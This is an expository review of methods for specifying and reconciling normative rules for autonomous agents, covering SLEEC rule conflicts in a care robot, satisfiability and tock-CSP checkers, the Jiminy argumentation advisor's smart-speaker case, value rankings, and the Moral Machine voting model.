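Suppose the robot finds the user on the floor at minute 0 and the user refuses help. R3 now forbids a call from minute 0 to minute 4. If the smoke alarm sounds at minute s, R2 requires a call between s and s + 2. Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, define deadlines and bans so that both include their end points. The robot therefore cannot obey both rules if the whole of R2's period lies inside the ban:

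0 ≤ s and s + 2 ≤ 4, which means 0 ≤ s ≤ 2.

| Smoke alarm at minute | Call due by minute | Time left for the call if the ban lasts 4 minutes | Time left if it lasts 1 minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | none | after 1, up to 2 |
| 1 | 3 | none | after 1, up to 3 |
| 2 | 4 | none | from 2 to 4 |
| 3 | 5 | after 4, up to 5 | from 3 to 5 |

So if there is a fire within two minutes after the fall, the robot must break one rule or the other. The same conflict arises if an alarm sounded up to two minutes before the fall and the robot has not yet called.

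The commentary by Calinescu and colleagues does not match their table of rules. The table has a four-minute ban, which gives the two-minute danger period above, but the commentary mentions a three-minute ban and a clash if the smoke alarm sounds within three minutes of the fall. A ban of b minutes and a deadline of d minutes clash for alarms in the first b − d minutes after the fall. With the two-minute deadline, a three-minute ban would give a danger period of one minute, and a danger period of three minutes would need a five-minute ban.

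Any ban shorter than two minutes leaves time for the call, and Calinescu and colleagues propose one minute. This repair disadvantages the user, because a refusal now binds the robot for one minute instead of four, even when there is no fire.

### The person who cannot answer

R3 has a worse fault, which involves no other rule. The stakeholders wrote its defeater to protect the user's autonomy, but an unconscious user cannot assent. The measure humanAssents is then false, so the defeater applies and the robot may not call for help, even though this is when help matters most. After four minutes the ban ends, but no rule then obliges the robot to call, so the user can be left on the floor.

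The cause is the proxy. A missing "yes" can mean that the user refuses or that the user can't speak, and R3 treats these alike. Calinescu and colleagues therefore add a measure, userResponsive, which records whether the user reacts at all. In their revised rule, R3', the ban applies only to a user who is responsive and does not assent, and it lasts one minute:

| State of the user | R3 | R3' |
|---|---|---|
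| assents | call within 4 minutes | call within 4 minutes |
| responds and refuses | no call for 4 minutes | no call for 1 minute |
| does not respond | no call for 4 minutes | call within 4 minutes |

The robot needs a new capability for this, such as asking "Are you okay?" and using a perception system to detect a reply. If a user hears the question and ignores it, the robot will treat them as unresponsive and call for help against their wishes. Most stakeholders would probably accept this error more readily than the old one.

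R3' can still clash with R2. In the semantics of Feng and colleagues, a rule applies again each time its trigger occurs. If the camera reports the person on the floor at minute 0 and again at minute 1, and the person refuses help both times, the ban runs until minute 2. A smoke alarm at minute 0 then leaves no time for the call. The engineers can avoid this by letting each fall produce only one event, but the rules don't require it. In their plan for building the robot, Calinescu and colleagues also let a smoke alarm override the ban. That would prevent the clash, but R3' does not include the override, so a stakeholder would not learn of it from reading the rule.

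### Four faults in a set of rules

Faults like these are hard to spot by reading, so researchers have defined them precisely enough for a program to search for them. Feng and colleagues define them using traces. A trace is one possible history of the agent, with the events that occur, their times, and the value of every measure at each point. A set of rules allows some traces and excludes the rest.

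- **Conflict.** The agent cannot obey all the rules. In a vacuous conflict this happens whenever a certain rule applies, as when one rule requires the robot to open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request and another forbids it to open them within 40. In a situational conflict it happens only after certain histories, as with R2 and R3.
- **Redundancy.** Removing a rule allows no new traces, because the other rules already exclude everything that it excludes.
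- **Insufficiency.** The rules allow something that the stakeholders want to prevent. They have to describe this undesirable behaviour, called a concern, in the same language.
- **Over-restrictiveness.** The rules exclude something that the agent exists to do. The stakeholders have to write down this purpose as well.

R3' illustrates insufficiency. In these semantics, the agent reads the measures in a condition when the trigger occurs. (Under the norm on recording visitors, an alarm that starts halfway through the minute therefore comes too late to cancel the duty to tell them.) A user might fall, tell the robot not to call anyone, and lose consciousness two minutes later. The robot would have read userResponsive when it found the user, so R3' would impose no duty to call unless a new HumanOnFloor event occurred. If a stakeholder describes this as a concern, a checker will find that the rules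 do not prevent it.

Rules can be over-restrictive because their combined time limits prevent an agent from fulfilling its purpose. Feng and colleagues describe a robot that must call support within 10 minutes of a user's fall and leave the user within 15 minutes of that call. The robot must therefore leave within 25 minutes of the fall. If its purpose includes staying with a fallen user for at least 30 minutes, it cannot do so under these rules.

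In *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models*, Feng, Marsso and colleagues (2024) advise stakeholders to resolve conflicts before other faults, because a conflict distorts the search for the rest. If a trigger always leads to a breach, no permitted trace contains that trigger, so a rule about it looks redundant and a concern about it looks impossible. Redundancies come last and do the least harm, and stakeholders may decide to keep some.

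### Checking two rules at a time

One way to find conflicts is to translate each rule into a process algebra, a notation for systems that run side by side and interact through events. Getir Yaman and colleagues use tock-CSP, a version of CSP in which an event called "tock" marks the passing of one time unit. A deadline becomes a limit on how many tocks may pass before the response, and a ban blocks an event until a set number of tocks have passed.

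The model checker FDR explores what the two processes can do together. For R2 and R3, it would reach a state where R2 lets no more time pass until the robot has called, while R3 still blocks the call. Neither a tock nor a call can happen, and this deadlock shows that the rules conflict. FDR then outputs the sequence of events that led there. To check for redundancy, it tests whether obeying one rule always means obeying the other. *Toolkit for Specification, Validation and Verification* (Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and Burholt, 2024) presents SLEEC-TK, a software environment that automatically translates stakeholders' rules in this way.

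Getir Yaman and colleagues chose tock-CSP because they could use the same translation later to verify a design of the robot. In their view, first-order logic would have made it easy to check the rules against one another but not to model-check the robot, while temporal logic would have made model checking easy but not checking the rules against one another. They applied the method to a robot that helps people dress and to a firefighting drone, using rules from lawyers and ethicists.

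The limitation is that the method compares rules in pairs. Take three rules about curtains:

- After a request, the robot signals at once that it will open the curtains, unless the user is underdressed.
- After the signal, it opens them within 20 minutes.
- After a request, it opens them within 30 minutes, unless the user is underdressed.

The rule with the 30-minute limit is redundant because the other two together guarantee the result within 20 minutes. Neither guarantees it alone, so comparing rules two at a time will not reveal the redundancy. If the limit after the signal were 40 minutes, the 30-minute rule would be needed.

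### Checking the whole set at once

Feng and colleagues instead translate the entire set of rules into first-order logic, which can state facts about "every" event and "some" event of a given kind. Each event becomes an object with a time, and each measure becomes a value at a time. In simplified form, R2 and the ban in R3 become:

- For every smoke alarm at time s, there is some call at a time t with s ≤ t ≤ s + 2.
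- For every fall at time f without assent, there is no call at a time t with f ≤ t ≤ f + 4.

A program called a satisfiability checker then searches for a trace that makes all the formulas true. Most faults reduce to a question of this kind:

| Fault | What the program tries to find | Result that reveals the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuous conflict | a trace that obeys all the rules and in which the suspect rule applies | no such trace |
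| Redundancy | a trace that obeys all the other rules and breaks the suspect rule | no such trace |
| Over-restrictiveness | a trace that obeys all the rules and fulfils the purpose | no such trace |
| Insufficiency | a trace that obeys all the rules and contains the concern | a trace exists |

Situational conflicts need a more complex encoding, because the program has to fix a history and show that every continuation breaks some rule. If there is a trace, the tool, LEGOS-SLEEC, shows it as an example. Otherwise, the program produces a proof that no trace exists, and the tool uses the proof to highlight the clauses responsible.

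*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023) also argues for classical logic, on the grounds that these rules are simple enough to translate into it without the special operators of deontic logic. Ordinary logic-programming software can then check a set of rules for consistency and work out which obligations follow from what the robot observes.

### How stakeholders fared with the checker

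Feng and colleagues tried their approach on nine case studies, including care robots, drones that look for tree disease, and robots that work beside people in factories. The participants wrote 233 rules, in which the tool found 62 faults. Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025), in *LEGOS-SLEEC*, describe a study with the same number of rules but report 40 faults. They do not explain the difference. Depending on which count is used, there were about 17 or 27 faults per 100 rules, which is a lot for rules written by people who were trying to be careful.

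Two of the eight participants were engineers, and the others came from law, medicine, ethics, philosophy, psychology and safety analysis. According to Kolyakov and colleagues, the participants found writing rules in SLEEC hard and slow, although its developers often describe the language as accessible to people without technical training. The early tool did not flag misspelt names or undefined events, so participants had to guess what was wrong. The conflict reports were also cluttered because they listed every measure at every moment, and the case studies had 25 measures on average.

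Kolyakov and colleagues then improved the tool and tested it with a philosopher, a software engineer, a psychologist and a doctor. Each person used the old version to repair faults in some case studies and the new version in others. All four were faster with the new version. The average time to resolve a situational conflict fell by 43%, and the average for an insufficiency fell by 52%, though these percentages are rough because there were only four participants. Part of the gain came from automatic completion of names as people typed. The new version helped less with insufficiencies when it suggested many related rules, since reading nine suggestions is not much better than reading the whole set.

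These participants were professionals, so a study with care-home residents or their families would tell us more about whether the people who live with such a robot can help write its rules.

### Language models as assistants

Both checking methods treat the names of events and measures as labels without meaning. Feng, Marsso and colleagues give the example of a device with two rules for a low battery. One requires it to mute all notifications, and the other requires it to send the user a warning. A person can see the conflict, but a checker treats these as unrelated events that can happen together. ALMI has the same problem. Unless somebody states that an unresponsive person cannot assent, the checker will consider traces in which an unresponsive user assents.

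In 2024 Feng, Marsso and colleagues had GPT-4 propose such relations between names. A separate program removed proposals that contradicted one another, and stakeholders judged the rest. Over the nine case studies the model proposed 103 relations, and a majority of the four judges (an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher and a psychologist) accepted 53. For a car that gives way to emergency vehicles, 19 of its 25 proposals were wrong. But the accepted relations exposed 13 faults that the checker had missed, including six vacuous conflicts. The error rate of almost half comes from a model that newer ones have long since replaced. Having a model propose relations for people to judge probably still makes sense, because rejecting a wrong relation takes a reviewer little time, while a missing one can hide a conflict.

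The same work compared ways of writing rules, with a philosopher and a psychologist in one group and a lawyer and a doctor in the other. The systems were Tabiat, a phone app that tracks symptoms of lung disease, and Casper, a robot for people with dementia.

| Method | System | Rules | Faults left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance, check by hand | Tabiat | 19 | 0 |
| Guided by principles and capabilities, check by hand | Casper | 57 | 36 |
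| Guided, with the model's relations and the checker | Tabiat | 28 | 0 |
| Guided, with the model's relations and the checker | Casper | 26 | 0 |

The paper's text gives 34 faults for the guided method with a check by hand, but the 24 conflicts and 12 redundancies it lists add up to 36. The unguided group produced no faults because it wrote few rules, each about something different, and left many capabilities uncovered. A fault count of zero can therefore mean that the rules are good or that they cover little. Guidance made the rules more thorough, but with 57 rules the group could no longer check them by hand. The full method took at least twice as long as guidance alone. The stakeholders were also co-authors of the paper, although its authors kept those who developed the method apart from those who evaluated it.

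A later tool uses a language model to explain the checker's findings. FDR reports a conflict as a line that starts with the user's fall, continues with readings of an emergency level, and ends in a row of tocks. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu, 2025) gives this line to a model together with the rules and a description of the robot. The model returns a scenario in plain English, the names of the conflicting rules and two possible repairs.

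The researchers tested the model with two small groups of experts in law, ethics and psychology. Each group had 25 minutes per task to repair four faults planted by the researchers. Without the model, both groups ran out of time after fixing two. With it, both fixed all four, one group in 12.5 minutes and the other in the full 25. The participants said they felt more confident, but some of the model's suggestions contained syntax errors.

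The study is an encouraging demonstration but not much more, because it had only two groups and eight planted faults. Kleijwegt and colleagues measured how quickly the conflicts disappeared, but not whether the repaired rules still matched what the experts wanted. A mismatch is a real concern when a model proposes the repairs and time is limited.

### What a clean check leaves undecided

The parties could remove the clash between R2 and R3 after a single fall by shortening the ban, as Calinescu and colleagues do. They could also give the robot more than four minutes to report smoke, let it disregard a refusal whenever there is smoke, or abolish the user's right to refuse. A checker will accept any of these changes because each removes the conflict, but the fire service and the user would choose very differently. A consistent set of rules is also no evidence that the parties agree, because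 one engineer could write it alone and SLEEC rules do not record who asked for what.

The check also does not test whether assent was a good proxy. If humanAssents were replaced with a measure of what the user wanted before their memory began to fail, or of what their daughter wants, the formulas would keep the same shape and produce the same verdict, even though these wishes could be very different for a person with cognitive impairment. The checker did help expose the weakness of assent in the case of the unconscious user, but only after somebody had specified that the robot must be able to summon help for such a person, because it cannot test for a purpose or concern that nobody has written down.

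Calinescu and colleagues quote Alan Turing's remark that no set of rules can cover every conceivable circumstance, and they see no established way to decide when a set is sufficient. They call for deliberation methods that help stakeholders settle which values take priority, and for a formal criterion for when to stop adding defeaters. If the stakeholders cannot agree on the requirements, the project is cancelled. Calinescu and colleagues regard that as a positive outcome because it keeps an agent that could violate people's norms out of use. But cancellation also means that someone who falls at home alone has no robot that could call for help.

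## Can argumentation settle conflicts between stakeholders' norms?

A checker can show that two of the care robot's rules clash, but it cannot choose between a repair that suits the fire service and one that suits the user. The Jiminy advisor, the component that labels an agent's options according to its stakeholders' norms, is meant to make that kind of choice. It keeps each party's norms in a separate set, builds arguments from them and calculates which arguments can be accepted together.

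Alcaraz (2026) points out in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* that an agent may have less than a second to decide, so the parties take no part in the calculation. Instead, each has an avatar, a program that argues from the norms the party supplied in advance. Liao and colleagues do not want a majority of avatars to decide what is moral. One reason, according to Alcaraz, is that in a vote a party with a very relevant argument cannot put it to the others, even though it might have changed their position.

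### Arguments and their strength

An argument in this system is a chain that starts from facts, applies norms to them and ends in a conclusion. Liao and colleagues distinguish four types:

- A brute-fact argument states something the agent has observed, such as that the speaker collects data.
- An institutional-fact argument ends with a constitutive norm. The manufacturer is registered in Norway, and this counts as doing business there.
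- An obligation argument ends with a regulative norm. The speaker collects data, so it should protect its users' privacy.
- A permission argument ends with a permissive norm.

Obligations and permissions always come last in the chain. If the manufacturer ought to register in Norway but has not, the system does not infer that the manufacturer does business there. Liao and colleagues call that inference institutional wishful thinking.

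One argument attacks another if its conclusion conflicts with the other's conclusion or with a step on the way to it. Engineers list in advance which statements count against which, and a listed conflict may run in one direction only. Whether an attack succeeds depends on the strength of the two arguments:

| Type of argument | Is stronger than |
|---|---|
| Brute fact | institutional fact, obligation |
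| Institutional fact (constitutive norm) | obligation |
| Permission (permissive norm) | obligation |
| Obligation (regulative norm) | nothing |

Obligations rank below facts and permissions because a duty cannot change a fact, and a permission could not serve as an exception to a duty that overrode it. Permissions are not ranked against facts or one another. For example, a permission to leave the house does not conflict with the fact that someone stays in.

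An argument defeats another if it attacks it and is at least as strong as the step it attacks. A stronger argument also defeats a weaker one that attacks it, even if the listed conflict runs only from the weaker to the stronger. (None of this has to do with the defeaters in SLEEC rules.)

### Which arguments can stand together

The arguments and defeats form a graph called an argumentation framework. Phan Minh Dung introduced these graphs in 1995, and Alcaraz quotes the saying with which he summed up the idea: "The one who has the last word laughs best". An extension is a set of arguments that can be accepted together. Its definition has several steps:

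- A set is conflict-free if none of its members defeats another.
- A set defends an argument if it defeats everything that defeats that argument.
- A set is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its members.
- A complete extension is an admissible set that contains every argument it defends.

The grounded extension is the smallest complete extension. A preferred extension is a complete extension that is not contained in a larger one. A stable extension is a conflict-free set that defeats every argument outside it.

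Alcaraz gives an example with four arguments, in which b and d defeat a, c defeats b, and d defeats c. Nothing defeats d, so d is in and c is out. Only c defeats b, so b is also in, and a is out. The set {b, d} is the grounded extension, and it is also the only preferred extension and the only stable one.

The definitions give different results when arguments defeat each other in a cycle. If two arguments defeat each other, the grounded extension is empty, while each argument alone forms a preferred and stable extension. If three arguments form a cycle in which each defeats the next, the only preferred extension is the empty set and no stable extension exists.

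Liao and colleagues use preferred extensions in their main example because these accept as much as possible. They say that this choice greatly affects the advice. A moral dilemma exists when the extensions being compared contain conflicting obligations. If there is no dilemma, the advice consists of every obligation that appears in at least one extension.

### The norms of law, household and manufacturer

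The main example is the smart speaker whose recordings reveal a plan that would kill many people. The advisor starts from four facts: the manufacturer made the speaker, the speaker collects user data, the data indicate a grave threat, and the manufacturer is registered in Norway. Three parties supply two norms each. The right-hand column gives short names for the resulting arguments.

| Party | Norm | Argument |
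|---|---|---|
| Law | A manufacturer's device should comply with the law. | Comply |
| Law | A company that does business in Norway must comply with the European data protection regulation (GDPR). | GDPR |
| Household | A device that collects user data should protect its users' privacy. | Protect |
| Household | A device that finds a grave threat to society should report it to the authorities. | Report |
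| Manufacturer | A device that finds such a threat should collect data without the users' permission. | Collect |
| Manufacturer | Registration in Norway counts as doing business there. | Business |

The law cannot build the GDPR argument alone, because no norm of its own establishes that the manufacturer does business in Norway.

The engineers' list contains five conflicts. Three are mutual: Comply and Protect, Collect and Protect, and GDPR and Collect. The other two go one way, with Collect counting against Comply and Protect against Report. Liao and colleagues base the list on what the statements mean. The direction of the conflict between Collect and Comply turns out to matter, but it is hard to see how meaning alone could make collecting data without permission count against obeying the law and not the reverse.

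### Three dilemmas, then two, then five

The advisor works through up to four levels and can stop at the first one without a dilemma.

| Level | What the advisor puts together | Obligations in each preferred extension | Dilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing; each party stands alone | law: Comply; household: Protect; manufacturer: Collect | 3 |
| 2 | the parties' arguments | Collect and Report; or Protect | 2 |
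| 3 | the parties' norms | Comply, Report and GDPR; or Collect and Report; or GDPR and Protect | 5 |
| 4 | norms, with priorities between the parties | Comply, Report and GDPR | 0 |

At level one, the household has already dropped its own wish to report the threat, because Protect defeats Report and Report does not defeat Protect. Each party is left with one obligation, and each of the three obligations conflicts with the other two.

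At level two, all the arguments go into one graph, although each still uses only one party's norms. Collect defeats both Comply and Protect. Once Protect is defeated, no remaining argument defeats Report, so Collect and Report can be accepted together. Alternatively, Protect can be accepted alone, since it defeats Comply, Collect and Report. The two remaining dilemmas are Collect against Protect and Protect against Report.

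Comply is in neither extension. It can defeat Protect but not Collect, and no argument that could defend it against Collect is compatible with it. The two dilemmas about obeying the law have therefore disappeared only because Comply has been excluded. If Comply could also defeat Collect, Comply and Report would form a third extension, and level two would have four dilemmas, one more than level one.

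At level three, the advisor pools the norms themselves, so one argument can use norms from different parties. The manufacturer's norm on registration supplies the step missing from the law's GDPR norm, and together they produce the GDPR argument. This argument conflicts with Collect, so the manufacturer's own norm helps build a case against what the manufacturer wants.

The new argument, GDPR, increases the number of dilemmas to five. It defeats Collect and so defends Comply, which can stand again. This brings back Comply's conflicts with Protect and with Collect. The conflict between GDPR and Collect is new, and the two dilemmas from level two persist.

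A higher count is not obviously worse. At level two, the speaker had to choose between two courses of action, and neither included obeying the law. At level three, obeying the law is an option again, and the disagreement that was hidden at level two is visible.

The result here also depends on the choice of extension. At levels two and three, the grounded extension contains only the brute facts and the manufacturer's business in Norway. It contains no obligations, so the speaker faces no dilemma but also gets no guidance.

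### A permission in place of the GDPR norm

Pooling norms can also settle a dispute. In a variant of the case, Liao and colleagues replace the law's GDPR norm with one that permits a company doing business in Norway to leave its users' privacy unprotected. Levels one and two stay the same, since no party can use this permission alone. At level three, the manufacturer's registration norm activates it. Permissions are stronger than obligations, so no obligation can defeat the new argument.

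According to Liao and colleagues, the permission defeats both Protect and Collect. That leaves one preferred extension and no dilemma, so the speaker should comply with the law and report the threat. The three parties could reach this agreement only by combining their norms, which is the strongest argument for pooling norms instead of asking each party for a verdict.

Part of the result depends on how the engineers encode the permission. Oddly, permission to leave privacy unprotected can defeat an argument for collecting data without consent. On the published list of conflicts, this happens only if the permission's conclusion is "comply with the law", which the list treats as an opposite of protecting privacy. If the conclusion is "do not protect privacy", the permission defeats Protect but not Collect, and Collect then defeats Comply. There is still only one extension, but under it the speaker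 should collect data without permission and report the threat, and it no longer has a duty to obey the law. Both encodings remove every dilemma, but a household that read only the English sentence could not tell which one it had accepted.

### Priority between the parties

If a dilemma survives level three, the advisor uses norms of its own that rank one party above another in certain circumstances. The speaker has three:

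- If the device collects user data, the law takes priority over the manufacturer.
- If the device finds a grave threat, the law takes priority over the household.
- If it finds no such threat, the household takes priority over the law.

The first two apply here and change the defeats in the graph. Comply now defeats Protect and Collect, and neither can defeat it any longer. GDPR defeats Collect, which cannot defeat it. Because Protect is out, nothing opposes Report. In the one remaining extension, the speaker should comply with the law, comply with the GDPR and report the threat.

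An extension may contain the priorities that decide whether it is acceptable, so the advisor must avoid circular reasoning. Liao and colleagues adapt a test that Gerhard Brewka published in 1994. The advisor applies the priorities in each candidate set, recalculates which arguments defeat which, and keeps the set only if it is still an extension. All three sets from level three contain the same two priorities, and only the set with Comply, Report and GDPR passes.

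The advisor needs a further rule to compare arguments built from several parties' norms. It ignores the contributors that the two arguments share, and for one argument to win, each of its remaining contributors must outrank each of the other's. Taken literally, this rule has the strange effect that an argument wins automatically if it is the only one with contributors left. For example, GDPR draws on the law and the manufacturer, while Collect draws only on the manufacturer, so GDPR would win even if the priority norms ranked the manufacturer above the law.

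Level four can also fail, leaving several extensions or none. Liao and colleagues suggest that the advisor could then either leave the agent free to choose or pass on the obligations from a largest group of extensions that contains no dilemma, but they do not settle on either option.

### A party that promotes itself

Suppose the law's norms take priority over the household's whenever a situation is life-threatening. The speaker records a remark that counts as a threat to life under the law's norms and as a joke under the household's. If the law's classification were enough to activate this priority, the priority would then protect that same classification from the household's objection.

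Liao and colleagues guard against this with an additional condition. The advisor first considers only the facts, the constitutive norms and the priority norms, and finds the extensions of that smaller graph with all parties treated as equal. A priority can take effect only if it appears in one of these extensions. In their abstract example, the rival's classification defeats the self-serving one, but not the reverse, so the self-serving classification is rejected before its priority can take effect. Without the condition, both outcomes would be acceptable.

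The safeguard is weaker if the two classifications defeat each other, as "threat" and "joke" naturally would. The smaller graph then has two preferred extensions. One contains the law's classification and the priority it activates, and passes both tests. The household's classification also passes, so the law does not win outright, but the advisor may face a dilemma.

The smart-speaker example does not use the safeguard. Its priorities depend on whether the device collects data and whether it has found a threat, and the example takes both as given. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that what legally counts as a threat is debatable. People in a real household would probably argue about that first.

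### Explaining the advice

A graph of defeats can answer a question about the advice by tracing the arrows backwards. If the household asks why the speaker reported the recording, the answer runs as follows:

1. The device found a grave threat, and the household's own norm says that such threats should be reported.
2. Only Protect opposed that argument.
3. Comply defeated Protect.
4. Protect and Collect would have defeated Comply, but the priority norms removed both defeats.

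The same trace shows why the speaker did not protect privacy. Liao and colleagues take the requirement to explain why an alternative did not happen from Tim Miller, who studied explanation through social science and concluded that people want to know why one thing happened instead of another. An explanation can also be a dialogue in which the user challenges one step at a time. Liao and colleagues note that the GDPR gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions, and they argue that formal proofs, which a regulator might accept, explain little to ordinary users.

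This kind of explanation is faithful because it consists of the steps that produced the advice. It also exposes weak reasoning. According to the trace, the speaker reports a plot that threatens many lives because complying with the law defeats protecting privacy. But neither of the law's two norms mentions reporting, so no law required the report.

Openness has disadvantages for the parties. Alcaraz observes that a manufacturer may not want to reveal how its product works or which agreements with other companies its norms are based on. The parties also lose the strategic choices they would have in a live debate, such as when to raise or withhold an argument.

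### Where the agreement comes from

Levels one to three settled nothing in the main example, so the priority norms decided the outcome. Liao and colleagues assume that these norms are given and say only that their source depends on the domain. If the parties reversed the priority norm for dangerous situations and ranked the household above the law, the same calculation would lead the speaker to protect privacy and comply with the GDPR instead of reporting the plot.

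Level four therefore requires the parties to have already made the kind of agreement that the advisor is supposed to produce. They don't need to agree on a complete ranking, because each priority applies only under a stated condition. People who would never accept that the law always comes first might accept that it does when lives are in danger. But the conditions depend only on the situation, not on the subject of the dispute, so once the speaker has found a threat, the law outranks the household on everything, including matters unrelated to the threat.

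Liao and colleagues compare priority norms to private international law, which determines whose law governs a cross-border inheritance or contract. They note that each country has its own rules for such cases, while a Jiminy has a single set for all parties. Whoever writes that set has more influence over hard cases than any of the stakeholders.

### One line in the list of conflicts

The final advice obeys the GDPR, a law that protects personal data, but leaves the users' privacy unprotected. This result comes from the list entry that sets complying with the law against protecting privacy. The priorities alone do not produce it, because GDPR and Protect do not conflict and one of the level-three extensions contains both.

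If the engineers deleted only the entry that declares legality and privacy incompatible, Comply and GDPR would still defeat Collect. Nothing would then threaten Protect, which would still defeat Report. The speaker should then obey the law, comply with the GDPR, protect privacy and say nothing about the plot, so the police would no longer learn of a danger to many lives.

The same entry also causes a problem when the speaker has found no threat. Report and Collect then do not arise, and the household takes priority over the law, so Protect defeats Comply, while nothing opposes GDPR. The resulting advice is to protect privacy and comply with the GDPR, but it omits the general duty to comply with the law, which includes the GDPR.

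The calculation is correct given its input and makes the effect of the entry easy to find, so these results do not count against argumentation itself. They show that the parties have to agree on the list of conflicts as well as their norms, because they all share that list and a mistake in it affects everyone's arguments. A legal norm about reporting, such as a duty to warn, would support the result better than a general clash between law and privacy.

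Liao and colleagues say they aim to build a system in which the parties can state and discuss their recommendations, not to solve the speaker's dilemma. Slavkovik and van der Torre, who helped design the advisor, have since returned to that dilemma with two other researchers in *Whistleblowing and the machine* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026). The four researchers find the speaker's duty to alert the authorities unclear and want regulators to take an informed position on privacy at home. They think the law should protect that privacy to a very high degree, whereas the advice in the worked example is to give it up as soon as the speaker finds a threat.

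### Running out of time

The number of candidate extensions can grow exponentially. If a graph contains ten separate pairs of arguments that defeat each other, it has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 preferred extensions, one for each way of choosing one argument from every pair. Each higher level adds arguments or changes defeats. A self-driving car cannot wait for the advisor to examine every extension.

Liao and colleagues reply that the advisor can run as an anytime algorithm, which keeps improving its answer until a deadline. It starts at level one and moves up while there is time. They generally expect higher levels to give better advice. For sensitive applications, they suggest stopping at the first level without a dilemma, so that the advisor does not favour a party unless it has to.

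Their own example does not fit the anytime reply well. The number of dilemmas rises from two to five between levels two and three, and there is no dilemma-free recommendation until level four. If the deadline came before then, the speaker would have no agreed advice. More time guarantees a larger graph but not a steadily improving answer.

Using an extension that is faster to compute would help only in some cases. Alcaraz cites an algorithm that finds the grounded extension in polynomial time, but in the speaker's case that extension doesn't determine what to do until level four has changed the defeats. Computation time isn't a real problem for a household device with six norms and a few seconds to spare. It is most difficult for vehicles, which have to apply many norms in little time.

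### The 2019 version ranked values

An earlier design tried to settle conflicts by ranking values instead of parties. Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre (2019), in *Building Jiminy Cricket*, describe a smart home whose air sensors detect marijuana in a teenager's room. Possession is illegal there. The house can do nothing, alert the parents, or alert the police as well. Its stakeholders and its own background knowledge supply five arguments:

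| Argument | Source | Reasoning | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents | parents | The parents should be told, and then the house should not alert the police. | health, responsibility, autonomy |
| Police | law | The behaviour is illegal, so the house should alert the police. | health, legality |
| Customer | manufacturer | The house should do good to customers and not report them unless the law requires it. | good to consumers, privacy |
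| Medical | teenager | If the smoking has a medical purpose, one cannot conclude that it is illegal. | none |
| Recreational | background knowledge | An observation shows that the smoking is recreational. | none |

The Medical argument is that the rule about reporting illegal behaviour to the police does not apply to the teenager's smoking. It leaves both the rule and the fact of the smoking unchallenged, which specialists call undercutting. The Recreational argument removes this objection by contradicting its assumption, which is called undermining. The Parents and Police arguments have contradictory conclusions, so they rebut each other.

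There are two preferred extensions, one consisting of Police and Recreational and the other of Parents, Customer and Recreational. If the house had no evidence about the purpose of the smoking, Medical would stand and defeat Police. Only one extension would remain, and the house would not call the police. A question of fact would then settle the moral conflict without any ranking.

Since the evidence is there, Liao and colleagues choose between the extensions by the values attached to them. They rank legality first, followed by responsibility, privacy, autonomy, good to consumers and health. They then compare two rules for turning a ranking of single values into a ranking of sets:

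- Under the democratic rule, a set is at least as good as another if, for every value in the other set, it contains one at least as important. With a complete ranking, this comes down to comparing the highest value in each set. The set with Police wins, because it contains legality.
- Under the elitist rule, a set is at least as good as another if the other contains some value that none of its own values falls below. This comes down to comparing the lowest value in each set. Both sets contain health, so they tie.

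Under the democratic rule, the decision is to call the police because of one value, even though the other set serves five. The elitist rule is stranger, because an additional good reason can weaken a party's case. If the parents had not claimed to be acting for their child's health, the lowest value in their set would be "good to consumers", which ranks above health, and they would win.

The ranking decides the outcome here, as the priority norms do in the later version. If responsibility came first, the democratic rule would favour the parents. Liao and colleagues expect certification authorities to supply the ranking when they approve a system for sale, and think users might set it themselves for a non-critical system. A family that could set the ranking would be unlikely to choose the order that leads to police involvement. Liao and colleagues concede that a conflict between arguments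 may rest on a conflict between values, so the parties may need another layer of argument to agree on the ranking.

It also raises a fairness problem that pooling norms makes worse. A user who enters their norms last, knowing those of the manufacturer and the law, may have an unfair advantage. The user could add a constitutive norm that completes a useful argument, as the manufacturer's registration norm completed the GDPR argument, or leave out one that would help an opponent.

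By 2023 the designers had given up a fixed order of values because the parties may not agree on one. Making party priorities a last resort is an improvement, since some disputes can be settled without ranking the parties. But the earlier design had the advantage of weighing arguments by what was at stake rather than by whose arguments they were.

### Proofs and examples, but no trial

Liao and colleagues support the design with mathematical proofs and variants of the smart-speaker case, but report no experiment. They prove, for example, that the facts and obligations within a single extension never contradict each other, so the advisor cannot recommend two conflicting duties from the same extension. The proofs do not show whether a household would recognise its views in the norms, or whether a regulator would accept the result. In their extended abstract, they say that the shortcomings of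 any such method are still difficult to evaluate, beyond the obvious engineering problems.

Alcaraz built on the Jiminy advisor by combining similar avatars with an agent that learns by trial and error, because reasoning from explicit norms alone often works poorly in large and uncertain environments. He trained the agent in simulated taxi environments and recorded its rewards and norm violations. These measures can show whether an agent learns to follow the avatars' verdicts, but not whether real stakeholders would regard those verdicts as an agreement.

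## Can stakeholders vote on or negotiate the norms?

The Jiminy advisor needs priority norms and a list of conflicts before it can settle a dispute. The parties could supply these by voting or bargaining. Under another proposal, the parties don't take part, and the agent estimates what they would have agreed to.

### Eighteen million choices between two crashes

The largest vote so far was on single cases, not norms. On the Moral Machine website, visitors chose between two outcomes for a self-driving car whose brakes had failed, such as killing three passengers or killing two pedestrians. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) used 18,254,285 of these choices, made by 1,303,778 people, to build a program that decides new cases.

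The program describes each outcome x by 23 features. They record whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, how many there are of each of 20 characters (a pregnant woman, a female doctor and a dog among them), and how many there are in total. Each voter gets a list of 23 weights, β, and the voter's score for an outcome is β·x, the sum of the features multiplied by their weights. Since people waver, the model gives only a probability that the voter prefers x to z:

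P(x over z) = Φ(β·(x − z))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It equals one half when the two outcomes score the same and approaches one as the gap grows. The program picks the weights that make the voter's actual choices most probable.

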